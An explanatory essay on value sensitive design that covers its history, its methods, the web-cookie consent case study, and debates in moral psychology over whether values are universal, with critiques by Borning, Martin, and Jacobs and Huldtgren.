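# Value sensitive design for AI systems when values depend on context and change over time

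## What value sensitive design is and where it came from

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking human values, especially moral ones, into account throughout the making of a technology. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the psychologist Peter Kahn laid its groundwork in the United States in the early 1990s. Most early projects dealt with information technology, including web browsers, office displays, robots and simulations of city growth. Artificial intelligence was among the subjects from the beginning. Engineers have since used the method for wastewater treatment plants and wind parks.

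The founders held that people everywhere share some values in the abstract, but these values take different forms in different cultures and periods. Later writers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, added that values can change while a technology is in use and that designers should plan for this. Each claim complicates the design of an AI system that people will use for years and in several settings. A setting here means the place, activity, roles and customs in which someone uses a system.

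### Values and stakeholders

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) use "value" to mean whatever a person or group considers important in life, rather than a price. Their examples include children, morning tea, a walk in the woods and good science. The current definition puts more weight on morality. In a book also titled *Value sensitive design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) define a value as "what is important to people in their lives ...".

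Friedman's first definition, from 1997, was narrower than either and covered only welfare and justice. Even then she preferred the term "human values" to "moral values", because a question of taste or custom can become a moral one in some settings. Most people in Western societies regard wearing a bathrobe as a personal choice, but many of them would think a guest who wore one to a dignitary's funeral had shown disrespect and so done something wrong.

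The definition does not specify which ethical theory a designer should follow. Some moral philosophers have complained that this leaves the method underspecified. Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophers will not settle their disputes soon and technology will keep developing in the meantime, so each project has to supply its own ethical framework. For instance, Aimee van Wynsberghe applied care ethics to the design of health care robots, and Mary Cummings drew on just war theory.

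Designers must also decide whose values to count. In the 1990s, designers in computing usually counted those of users. VSD's founders chose the wider term "stakeholder" and distinguished two kinds. Direct stakeholders are the people or organisations that use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. In their standard example, a computerised medical-records system, the direct stakeholders are the doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurance companies that work with the records. Patients are indirect stakeholders because the system can help or harm them even if they never use it. Friedman and colleagues observed that designers had often given too little thought to patients' privacy. Society at large may also be an indirect stakeholder, since record systems can affect the economics of health care.

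Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, and one person can move between them. A police officer who drives a patrol car with a video camera is a direct stakeholder in the camera. She becomes an indirect stakeholder when a colleague's car films her on an evening walk.

An early study by Kahn, Friedman and others shows why indirect stakeholders deserve separate attention. The researchers put a large plasma screen in an office, showing a live view of the plaza outside, to find out whether a view on a screen brings some of the benefits of a real window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders. The indirect stakeholders were the people crossing the plaza, who did not know that their images were appearing on a screen indoors. The team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 at length. In the preliminary results, the people in the plaza worried more about the images being displayed than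 the people watching from the office did, a difference that a study of office workers alone would have missed. Among those surveyed, more women than men expressed concern about their privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo.

Friedman and Hendry concede that the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders has limits. No procedure guarantees a complete list of stakeholders, and classifying them this way does not settle when an indirect stakeholder's interests should outweigh a direct stakeholder's.

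### The three investigations

VSD consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, the team analyses who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what those values mean. What the team takes a value to mean is called a conceptualisation. For example, Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe proposed in 2000 that people trust when they are vulnerable to harm from others, yet believe that those others would not harm them even though they could. A year earlier, the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, an American advisory body, had used the same word for systems that perform as expected in matters such as correctness, security and reliability. The meaning a team starts from affects whether it will want to test machines or learn about the good will of the people users deal with through the system.

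In empirical investigations, researchers study how stakeholders understand a value, how they rank it against conflicting values, and whether they act as they say they do. The methods include interviews, surveys, observation, experiments and physiological measurements. Researchers may also study an organisation, including its incentives and how it trains staff.

Technical investigations focus on the technology itself. In some, a team examines how an existing design helps or hinders a value. For example, some video systems for scattered work groups show each office as a blur, which favours the individual's privacy, while others show clearly who is present and what they are doing, which favours the group's awareness of its members. In others, a team builds something to support a value it has already analysed. For example, a notification service that L. Fuchs developed in 1999 gives one person's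 wish for privacy priority over colleagues' wish to know what that person is doing.

A project can begin with any of the three, and the results of each are supposed to feed back into the others.

### The interactional stance

Value sensitive design combines studies of people with studies of technology because its founders believe the two affect each other, a view they call the interactional stance. They hold that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but that its actual use also depends on its users' goals. They reject both the idea that designers permanently build values into a device and the idea that social forces alone determine how it affects people's lives.

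Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a screwdriver. It is well suited to turning screws, and people also use it to pry things open or dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle or a pillow. Similarly, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability within an organisation easy and privacy difficult, whatever its designers intended.

Campaign contribution records in the United States show how a balance between values can depend on a feature that nobody thinks of as a design choice. The records were open to the public, but anyone who wanted to read them had to travel to the office that kept them. This effort gave contributors some privacy while still allowing democratic scrutiny. When offices began putting the records online, they removed that effort and ended the old balance. Friedman and Hendry use the case to show that a change made for the sake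 of one value will probably affect others, and they do not say whether the new balance is better or worse.

The interactional stance implies that designers have only partial control. Different groups may use the same technology for different ends, and its effects in one setting do not reliably predict its effects in another. Users' reactions lead to redesigns, which lead to new reactions, so later uses of a system may be quite different from the first ones. Friedman and Hendry therefore advise teams to keep evaluating a system after its release where they can. They also accept that the right decision may be to build nothing or to return to an older solution, as when a team finds that electronic voting machines lack a reliable chain of custody and recommends paper instead. In *Value sensitive design*, Vetter (2021) reviewed the book from the standpoint of technology assessment (the study of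 a technology's likely consequences) and welcomed this attention to unintended effects.

### Origins

By the late 1980s personal computers had carried computing out of universities and large companies into ordinary life. Friedman and Hendry name four research communities that were already working on the connection between computing and values:

- Computer ethics, a field mainly of applied moral philosophers, used existing moral theory to clarify problems such as privacy and agency.
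- Social informatics, whose members were mostly social scientists, studied how computers changed the organisations that adopted them and how people worked around the machines to reassert their own values.
- Research on computer-supported cooperative work dealt with the design of tools for collaboration, at first mostly for small groups of computer professionals.
- Participatory design grew up in Scandinavia, where unions were strong and the law gave workers a say in running the firm. Its practitioners brought workers' knowledge into the design of the systems they would have to use.

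In Friedman and Hendry's account, the philosophers and social scientists offered little guidance to engineers. The other two communities designed things, but within the workplace and with a limited range of values in mind, such as cooperation or workplace democracy. VSD was meant to cover any value, technology or sphere of life. Friedman helped found VSD, so the account naturally describes the older fields by what they lacked. It also makes clear how much VSD took from them. For example, the idea that people and technology shape each other owes a good deal to social informatics.

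Value sensitive design began with a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed human agency and its implications for responsible computing. They used that analysis to consider technical features and ended by calling for empirical research on people's moral psychology, so the three investigations were already there in outline. Friedman introduced the name in 1996, in a short article for the magazine *Interactions*, and in 1997 she edited the volume *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*. She and her colleagues rejected labels such as "value-centered design" because they seemed to imply that values would dominate every other concern in the technical work, whereas the method was meant to run alongside ordinary engineering.

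Two workshops funded by the US National Science Foundation turned the idea into a research programme. In May 1999 Friedman met four others in Washington, DC, to set an agenda, and in September 2000 she and the computer scientist Alan Borning brought nearly 30 people to Seattle. By then Friedman and Kahn had joined Borning at the University of Washington, where the three founded a laboratory for VSD. Around 2000 the group decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or population, because they expected work across many domains to expose blind spots in the method. They also decided to argue for the method by building things, so that sceptics would have to contend with a working artefact as well as a paper.

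Friedman and Kahn gave an early description of VSD in a 2003 handbook chapter. Their paper with Borning, circulated as a draft that year and published in 2006, set out the theory with three case studies. The 2019 book collects 17 methods and reports from 10 fields of application. The Value Sensitive Design Lab now points readers to the second edition, published by MIT Press in 2026, as the definitive account.

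In Europe, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven led efforts to combine VSD with research on responsible innovation. Visitors travelled between Delft and the laboratory in Seattle, and van den Hoven helped to organise workshops on the method's future in Aarhus in 2015 and Leiden in 2016. Delft is also the university most closely associated with design for values, the wider family of methods that includes VSD. The literature also grew quickly. A Google Scholar search for the method's name found 460 new works for 2010 and 935 for 2016, though this counts all works that use the phrase, whether or not they apply the method.

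### Informed consent and the web cookie

The first published project to make full use of all three investigations ran from about 1999 to 2002. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues wanted web browsers to support informed consent for cookies. A cookie is a small record that a website stores through a visitor's browser so that it can recognise the browser later. Cookies make personalised pages possible but also let companies track people. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2000 US Federal Trade Commission report that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

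The team began with a conceptual investigation. They drew on the Belmont Report of 1978, in which an American commission had laid down ethical principles for research on human subjects, and adapted its account of informed consent to the web. Five criteria resulted, two for "informed" and three for "consent":

- Disclosure: users receive accurate information about the benefits and harms they can reasonably expect. If a site collects information about them, they should learn what it collects, who will have access, how long the information will be kept, what it is for, and whether and how their identity will be protected.
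- Comprehension: users interpret correctly what they have been told.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the decision. A less obvious kind of coercion arises when there is only one reasonable way to get a service that people need.
- Competence: users have the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires. Designers of sites for children have particular reason to think about this.
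- Agreement: users have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, in a place where they can find it, and can withdraw later.

The team used these criteria in a backward-looking technical investigation, auditing the major versions of the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, from 1995 to 1999. Over that time cookies had become more visible, and users had gained more options for refusing them and more information about their content. But neither browser informed users of the harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, which is the main requirement of disclosure. Internet Explorer users who did not want third-party cookies, which are set by a site other than the one being visited, had to decline them one at a time. Neither browser notified users before a site used a cookie it had already stored, or explained the purpose. Throughout the five years, both browsers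 accepted every cookie by default without notifying the user.

The browsers of 1999 had many more privacy features than those of 1995, but the audit's criteria showed that a novice who never opened the settings was no better off in terms of informed consent.

Next the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser, adding a sidebar that showed an entry each time a site set a cookie. Entries for third-party cookies were red and the rest green, so that users could notice them in their peripheral vision. Clicking an entry opened a tool where users could learn about that cookie and manage it immediately.

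The team tested the design with users during development. In the 2019 book, Friedman describes the results as mostly positive, but the tests also showed that the five criteria were incomplete, because repeatedly asking for explicit consent burdened users. The team saw two dangers. People who face a stream of requests about trivial matters may become numb to them and not give proper attention to the request that matters, or they may find the requests such a nuisance that they accept or decline everything automatically. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires a design to meet the other five without unduly diverting users from what they came to do.

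The sixth criterion makes limiting distraction part of informed consent as well as usability. The founders' own paper lends some support to a different reading, that the criterion gives up some consent for the sake of a usable browser. In a passage on usability, Friedman and colleagues describe a browser setting that asks about every cookie as good for informed consent and bad for usability. Under the sixth criterion, that judgement no longer holds. The setting gives users every opportunity to agree or refuse, but if it teaches them to click without reading, their consent is hardly informed.

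The team's understanding of informed consent thus changed during the work, probably because the setting was new. A person considering whether to join a medical study makes the decision once or a few times, with someone there to answer questions, so no rule about distraction is needed. On the web, users face the same question on page after page. The tests did not set out to measure whether users themselves came to care more or less about consent.

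Users also wanted to know when and why a site was using a cookie, as opposed to storing one. No browser could fix this, because the protocol by which browsers and websites exchange data had no adequate way to convey that information. The project succeeded as a proof of concept, in that a team carried the method through to working software. But there was no comparison team working without VSD, so the project cannot show that the method improved the result. It also did not solve the problem of online consent. Almost two decades later, Friedman still described good solutions as elusive and thought that some of the remaining difficulties might need policy and regulation as well as better design.

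## The psychology behind it and the dispute over shared values

The founders' belief that people everywhere share some values came largely from developmental psychology. Friedman trained at the University of California, Berkeley, under the psychologist Elliot Turiel and the anthropologist John Ogbu. Kahn had also worked with Turiel, and the two wrote a 1988 paper that Friedman and colleagues cite on trust. Turiel studied how children decide that an act is wrong. His work gave VSD a way to sort values into kinds and a reason to expect cultures to agree on some of them.

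### Moral, conventional and personal judgments

Before Turiel, the leading theorists of moral development were Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg. Both thought young children confuse morality with obedience and learn to separate the two only as they mature. Turiel argued that children separate the two early because they learn about each through different experiences. A child who sees one classmate hit another can tell from the tears why it was wrong, but somebody has to teach her the custom that pyjamas are wrong for school.

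His theory, known as domain theory, distinguishes three kinds of judgment. Friedman and Hendry describe them as follows:

- Moral judgments concern what people ought to do. People justify them by appeal to justice, fairness, rights or human welfare.
- Conventional judgments concern shared ways of behaving that help social life run smoothly, such as forms of address.
- Personal judgments concern matters that people regard as their own business, such as the choice of a hobby.

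To find out whether a child sees a rule as moral or conventional, a researcher describes a misdeed and asks whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it, if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. The researcher also asks how serious the misdeed was and why it was wrong. A child who says that it would be wrong whatever the rule and wherever it happened, and mentions harm or unfairness, is treating the matter as moral, while a child who says that it would be fine without the rule is treating it as a convention.

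One four-year-old girl had seen a boy at her preschool hit another child too hard. She knew of a rule against hitting hard, but she thought hitting would be wrong even without the rule, because the other child could get hurt and start to cry. When the interviewer asked about some children who had been noisy, she said noise would be all right if there were no rule about it.

For an early study of the distinction, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed ten preschools and classified the incidents they saw as moral or conventional. They then interviewed children who had just seen the same incidents, and the children's views matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases. Judith Smetana reported a similar result in 1981, using pictures of ten misdeeds. Her preschoolers rated the moral misdeeds as more serious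 than the conventional ones and more often said they would be wrong even without a rule.

These studies are good evidence that very young children can tell clear moral violations from clear conventional ones, but they show less about unclear cases. The 83% measures agreement with the researchers' own classification, based on their own criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the misdeeds in Turiel's experiments as prototypical, such as hitting for moral violations and wearing pyjamas to school for conventional ones. Because the studies took place in American preschools, they also can't show whether people elsewhere draw the line in the same place.

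VSD adopted all three domains. Friedman and colleagues include conventions, such as standard protocols, and personal values, such as a preference for certain colours on a screen, but they emphasise moral values. Turiel's questions help to explain why. A hospital can make a new date format acceptable by announcing it, but an announcement would not make it acceptable to show patients' diagnoses to everyone in the waiting room. The founders left open whether a moral value must always outweigh a preference, listing this among the questions that each project's conceptual investigation should address.

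### Kahn's and Friedman's own studies

Kahn and Friedman used the same style of interview to study how children think about nature and pollution. In a study published in 1995, they interviewed 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades in a Black inner-city community in Houston. Most of the children thought it wrong to throw rubbish into the local bayou. Howe, Kahn and Friedman then put similar questions to 44 fifth graders in the Brazilian Amazon, some in the city of Manaus and others in a village on the Rio Negro. These children also judged that polluting the river broke a moral obligation. In both countries, the children mostly explained their judgments by pointing to harm to people, and less often said that animals or nature mattered in themselves.

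Kahn took such similarities as a sign that children in very different surroundings construct some of the same moral ideas. But the samples were small, and pollution is a favourable case for the theory because the harm is easy to see. Designers more often face questions where the harm is disputed or invisible.

In a 1997 study of adolescents, Friedman examined why many teenagers at the time saw nothing wrong with copying software. They might have cared less about property and privacy in general, or they might have held ordinary views about both but thought that electronic information was different. Her results suggested that the students' tolerance came more from how they understood the technology than from any lack of moral commitment.

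If she was right, people can agree on a value and still disagree about a technology because they have different beliefs about what it does and whom it harms. Turiel's defenders had already used the same idea to explain disagreements between cultures.

### What the founders claimed

Friedman and colleagues describe VSD as building on "the psychological proposition that certain values are universally held". They use privacy among the Inuit as an example of how a shared value can take different forms. A family in an igloo doesn't have the separate rooms that give most Western households privacy, but it has conventions that ensure some forms of privacy.

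On this account, how much agreement an observer finds across cultures depends on how abstractly she describes the value. She will find that cultures differ if she describes privacy through particular acts, such as closing a bedroom door, but she will find much more in common if she describes it as a way of controlling other people's access to oneself. The founders want designers to work at whichever level of abstraction suits the problem.

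The founders held that some values, but not all, exist in every society. In their 2003 handbook chapter, Friedman and Kahn argued that human welfare and the ownership of property are universal values. They accepted that cultures differ over other values, such as cooperation and competition, so a system might suit only one culture unless its designers made it adaptable.

A claim of this kind risks becoming true by definition. If a critic finds a society that ignores some form of privacy, a defender can describe privacy more abstractly, so that the description covers what the society does instead. To test the claim, one has to fix the description first and then look for a society where nothing fits it. Even if the claim passes, it gives a designer little guidance. If she knows that the Inuit value privacy, she knows to ask how they maintain it, but she still has to find out.

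The chapter also contained a list of 12 values that often matter in the design of computer systems. By 2006 the founders had added a thirteenth, courtesy. Friedman and Hendry reprint the longer list, with these working definitions in shortened form:

| Value | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, earn income from and bequeath an object or information |
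| Privacy | An individual's claim or right to determine what information about them others may receive |
| Freedom from bias | Freedom from systematic unfairness towards individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Making all people successful users of information technology |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways people believe will serve their goals |
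| Informed consent | Agreement that is informed, voluntary and competent |
| Accountability | Being able to trace actions to the person or institution responsible |
| Courtesy | Treating people with politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Sustaining ecosystems so that they meet people's needs |

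The founders called their list of 12 values incomplete, said that some entries overlap, and never presented it as the list of universal values. They traced most of it to two traditions in moral philosophy: deontology, which concerns duties and rights, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Designers paid little attention to values at the time, and the founders hoped that publishing the list would make the subject legitimate. The founders wrote that "they" have a distinct claim on resources in the design process, and many readers took "they" to mean the 12 values. Friedman and Hendry say that the wording was unfortunately ambiguous and that "they" meant human values in general.

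The entry for privacy defines it as an individual's control of information, which shows how easily a conceptualisation from one culture can be treated as the abstract value. In an Inuit household, the founders' own example, privacy has more to do with space and attention among people who already know a great deal about each other. A designer who accepted that privacy is universal and worked from this definition could overlook that form of privacy.

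### Do people everywhere draw the same line?

Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published a major challenge to domain theory in 1987. They wrote 39 short cases in which somebody breaks a rule that is important in the United States or India, and conducted about 600 interviews. They interviewed 180 children and 60 adults in Chicago. In Bhubaneswar, a temple town in the Indian state of Orissa, they interviewed the same numbers of Brahmin children and adults, and 120 people from castes then known as untouchable.

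People in both cities thought it wrong to kick a sleeping dog for no reason or to break a promise to give a son a present. But Brahmins regarded it as one of the gravest offences on the list for a son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and they also condemned a widow who ate fish several times a week. Most of the Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

The Brahmins' explanations of these judgments mattered more to domain theory than the disagreement itself. Turiel would have expected people to regard rules about food and haircuts as conventions, which are local and changeable. But the Brahmins treated many of these rules as binding in the same way as the rule against cruelty. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that the idea of a separate domain of convention might be specific to societies that put the individual first.

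Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups might share a moral principle but differ about the facts. Hindus in Bhubaneswar regarded fish as a "hot" food that stimulates sexual desire. They believed that a widow who ate it would be more likely to sleep with someone, offend her dead husband's spirit and suffer for it in her next life. Given these beliefs, eating fish does serious harm. If people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar held the same beliefs about fish, they might agree on whether a widow should eat it.

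The reply explains some of Shweder's cases well, but it needs a limit. If belief in any unseen harm counts as a difference about facts, then nearly every prohibition can be described as a rule against harm, and no observation could show that two cultures have different moral principles. People may also condemn an act first and come to believe in the harm afterwards.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to get round this problem in a 1993 study by writing stories in which nobody suffers. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and uses the pieces to clean her toilet. In another, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. The researchers put the stories to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal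 preference, as Turiel would predict. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs. Their emotional reactions predicted their moral judgments better than their beliefs about harm did.

Many participants said they saw a victim, which gives Turiel's side some support. Readers may not believe a researcher's statement that nobody was harmed. But emotion predicted judgment better than perceived harm did, which is hard to explain if every moral judgment rests on harm. The division by social status is also hard to explain by national culture, because the elite students in Brazil had more in common with those in Philadelphia than with poorer people in their own cities.

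Neither study refutes the founders' claim that certain values are universal. Everyone in Shweder's study objected to cruelty and broken promises, and Haidt's stories were not about whether harm matters. But the two studies do undermine the assumption that justice, rights and welfare cover everything people regard as moral. The people a system affects may have equally serious concerns about purity, respect for the dead or duty to a family. None of these is among the 13 values, and a designer who relied on the list might well dismiss them as custom.

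Umbrello (2018), in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, uses Haidt's later work to criticize VSD itself. Haidt argues that people usually reach a moral judgment by quick intuition and find reasons for it only when pressed. Umbrello contends that VSD claims a foundation of universal moral values, but that most of the values designers incorporate come from intuition. Cognitive biases can distort these intuitions, particularly when a technology is new and its effects are hard to trace. He proposes that designers use simple techniques to reduce bias rather than ignore their intuitions. One technique, from the writer J. Klein, is to imagine the technology as a person and ask how that person would behave in public and in private. However, Umbrello's argument is about how reliably people judge new technology. It does not rule out universal values, because people in every culture could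 share a value and still apply it badly.

### How priorities differ

Turiel and his critics studied the reasons people give for calling an act wrong. Other psychologists ask people how important various values are to them. AI researchers have borrowed more from this second line of research, partly because its surveys produce numbers they can compare with a model's output.

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach shaped the field with his 1973 book *The Nature of Human Values*. He defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. His survey asks respondents to rank 18 goals, such as freedom and a world at peace, and separately 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious. Rokeach assumed that people everywhere share much the same values, that these are fairly few, and that people differ mainly in how they rank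 them. His survey can therefore show differences in priorities but cannot identify a value that he left out.

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist in Israel, replaced the two lists with a theory of how values relate to each other. He reasoned that every society has to deal with people's biological needs, the coordination of their dealings with each other, and the survival of groups. From these requirements he derived ten basic values, each defined by the goal it expresses:

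- Self-direction: independent thought and action
- Stimulation: excitement and novelty
- Hedonism: pleasure
- Achievement: personal success by the standards of one's society
- Power: status and control over people and resources
- Security: safety and stability
- Conformity: restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations
- Tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
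- Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

In this scheme "universalism" is the name of one value that people can hold. It does not mean the theory that values are universal.

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, in the order above, except that conformity and tradition share a segment, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. For example, someone who seeks power over others will often have to act against universalism, whereas similar behaviour usually serves both conformity and security. The values also form two broader oppositions, between openness to change and conservation, and between concern for others and self-enhancement.

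Survey data can test whether values form the circle Schwartz proposed. In his original survey, respondents rate more than 50 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for something opposed to their values to 7 for supreme importance. Researchers then plot the items so that those whose ratings tend to rise and fall together lie near each other. If the theory is right, the items should fall into ten regions in roughly the predicted order. Schwartz reported this pattern from 20 countries in 1992, and later samples from many more countries broadly reproduced it. To compare priorities, researchers also subtract each person's average rating from their scores, because some people rate everything highly.

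In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi found that people in different countries ranked the ten values more similarly than the literature on cultural difference suggests. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries with schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average for all cultures, where 1 is a perfect match.

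Ronald Fischer and Schwartz analysed several large international surveys in 2011 and found that most of the variation in people's ratings of values lay within countries. Differences between countries accounted for a small share, although they were larger for some values, especially conformity. A designer who knows only that a user lives in Japan or Brazil therefore knows little about that user's priorities.

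These results fit the founders' view that people agree more about values in the abstract, but do not show that people agree about concrete cases. Two people can both rate benevolence at 7 and disagree about whether it requires telling a dying relative the truth. Ratings capture priorities at only one point in time, and those priorities can shift. They may also predict behaviour poorly. Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023), in *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?*, cite experiments in which values predicted behaviour unreliably when people thought about a situation in concrete terms or about the immediate future. Using a technology is usually concrete and immediate. Martin and colleagues propose that designers also study norms, the shared expectations that control behaviour in a group.

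### The charge that VSD is too universal

Alan Borning, one of VSD's three founders, criticised its position on universal values in a 2012 paper with Michael Muller. They warned that people who believe in universal values have sometimes concluded that their own group, culture or religion is the keeper of those values and must impose them on others, at times with tragic results. They also thought the position had put people off using VSD. They recommended that VSD take no stand on whether values are universal and leave researchers free to defend their own view in each project.

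Borning and Muller described what people have done with the belief that some values are universal, which does not make the belief false. Their practical advice does not require it to be false. They asked authors to explain who drew up a list of values, and to state their own background and assumptions instead of writing as an impersonal "we". A designer who knows that Western academics compiled the 13 values has a reason to look for others, even if those 13 are universal.

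Martin and colleagues argue that the evidence contradicts the assumptions of value sensitive design. They call the method biased towards "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. One of their main examples is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It collected 40 million responses in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. People in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to those of Americans, and Martin and colleagues infer that Western values do not represent those of the world's population.

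The experiment provides good evidence that people in different places make different trade-offs, but weaker evidence that they hold different values. Each question forced a choice between lives, so the answers could show how respondents ranked considerations but not whether anyone rejected one altogether. Its creators also reported preferences that were widespread across the world, such as sparing people before animals and more lives before fewer. The respondents were volunteers with internet access, so they were a poor sample of any country's population.

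A second argument relies on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and collectivism. David Saab used this contrast in 2008 to argue that privacy and autonomy belong to individualist cultures, and harmony and group cohesion to collectivist ones. He suggested that an American designer might let each user personalise an interface and record revisions under individual names. He thought users in Guatemala or Singapore would probably prefer a single interface and a record kept by the group. His example is a useful warning about the default settings of office software. But Hofstede's scores are averages for countries, and Fischer and Schwartz found large differences within countries, so it is risky to apply the scores to a particular group of users.

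The evidence from medicine is more persuasive because it concerns what people do. Martin and colleagues report that doctors in China are expected to seek informed consent from a patient's whole family. They also say that doctors in Eastern cultures typically disclose a terminal diagnosis to relatives and keep it from the patient. VSD's list includes autonomy and informed consent, and its definitions of both seem to assume that one person makes the decision. Someone who used these definitions to design a hospital system in China could misunderstand how people there make medical decisions.

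This example does not settle whether autonomy is universal. The founders could say that Chinese families also believe nobody should treat a patient against the interests and wishes of those responsible, but assign the decision to a different party. A critic could answer that the word "autonomy" no longer means much if a family may decide for a competent adult without telling her. The example does show that using the same word for a value does not remove the need to find out who decides, who receives the information and who may object.

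Martin and colleagues also cite a claim that Chinese has no word for justice. This argument is weak because modern Chinese has the word *zhengyi*, and people can care about something even if their language has no exact term for it. Martin and colleagues make a more useful related observation that Confucian thought joins justice to humaneness and propriety. A designer who treated fairness as a separate requirement might miss people's expectations about how to act fairly.

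In their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry moved away from the founders' earlier position, saying that VSD offers no definitive answer about whether universal values exist or how they should shape design. They still argue that the method nudges designers towards well-being, dignity and justice, which they describe as universal in nature. It does this by focusing on ethics and by requiring designers to consider indirect stakeholders as well as users, deal with conflicts between values, and consider how a technology and its social surroundings develop together.

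They also acknowledge that most VSD projects have taken place in the United States and Europe, and they ask how a method that treats stakeholders even-handedly and largely as individuals would work in a hierarchical or communal society. This problem is more serious than which values are on the list, because designers can add values, but the rule that an outsider's interests deserve consideration is part of the method. That rule is a moral commitment, and applying it in a society that ranks people by birth would mean taking a side.

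### The charge that VSD has too little ethical commitment

Some moral philosophers make nearly the opposite complaint, that VSD is underspecified. Anders Albrechtslund argued in 2007 that VSD draws on ethical theory without making clear which theories or values it includes. He feared that people could use such a neutral method to serve harmful values, even those of Nazism. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued a few years later that VSD had no way of distinguishing "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". A team that records what stakeholders consider important will collect all of these, and needs a reason to give some more weight than others.

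Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, connect this complaint with the dispute over universal values. They think it hardly matters whether people do share universal values, because even if psychologists proved that every human being holds a certain value, a designer would still need an argument that people ought to hold it. They call the step from what people value to what they ought to value the naturalistic fallacy, and say that VSD risks committing it when it relies heavily on studies of universal values.

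The founders knew of the problem, since Friedman and colleagues state that facts do not logically entail values. Their claim about universality is psychological, so by their own principle it cannot justify a design. Jacobs and Huldtgren are therefore right about how the claim could mislead a designer, although the founders did not openly use it to justify a design themselves.

Jacobs and Huldtgren's remedy is for each team to add an ethical theory. They consider three ways of doing so:

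- A team could start from a very general principle, such as the utilitarian one of doing the most good. They object that such principles are too abstract to determine what to do in a particular case.
- It could start from individual cases on which people already agree and reason by analogy. But a team needs some principle to tell it which similarities between cases matter, and this approach tends to leave the principle unstated.
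- It could start from a small group of mid-level principles for a given field. They recommend this approach and give as an example the framework that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine, which includes respect for autonomy.

The team then specifies a principle by spelling out who should apply it, to whom, and where, when and how. These principles are normally binding, but a stronger obligation can override them. Jacobs and Huldtgren expect people with different philosophies to agree more readily at this level. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may agree that medical researchers should respect autonomy, but for different reasons. Jacobs and Huldtgren also want the theory to be simple enough for engineers to use and able to justify a choice between values.

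They concede the main objection, that people rank, specify and balance the same principles differently. Two teams using the medical principles could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to tell a patient that she is dying. With a theory, each team would have to state its reasons, and others could examine them. This improves on an unexplained preference, but it would not guarantee that the teams agree or show that they had chosen the right theory. A team could also adopt a framework from Western medical ethics and bring back the bias that Martin and colleagues object to.

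Friedman and Hendry answer both groups of critics by letting each project choose its own ethical framework. However, researchers who adopt the perspective of a particular culture or community must explain its ethical basis and moral dimensions. They cannot justify a design merely by reporting that it follows local custom. This requirement rules out crude relativism, but each team still decides what counts as an adequate moral basis.

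### What a designer has to settle

Participants in this dispute often conflate two claims that philosophers distinguish. Descriptive relativism is the claim that different groups hold fundamentally different values, so they would disagree even if they accepted the same facts. Normative relativism is the claim that what is right for people to do depends on their own group's values. Shweder, Haidt and Schwartz produced evidence about descriptive relativism, but no survey or experiment can establish normative relativism.

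Neither claim follows from the other. If two societies disagree about whether girls should attend school, one of them may be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a value is right either, since most large societies accepted slavery for much of history. A person can also reject both forms of relativism and still think that the right act varies from place to place. For example, someone who believes that everyone is entitled to privacy can respect it in an igloo by following the household's conventions and in an office by closing the door.

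A designer needs to know what the people affected by her system value, and she can study that directly without deciding whether values are universal. If she finds that they disagree, or that they agree on something harmful, she has to decide what the system ought to do. This is a normative question about one case, and she cannot leave it open, because choosing any default means deciding it for someone.

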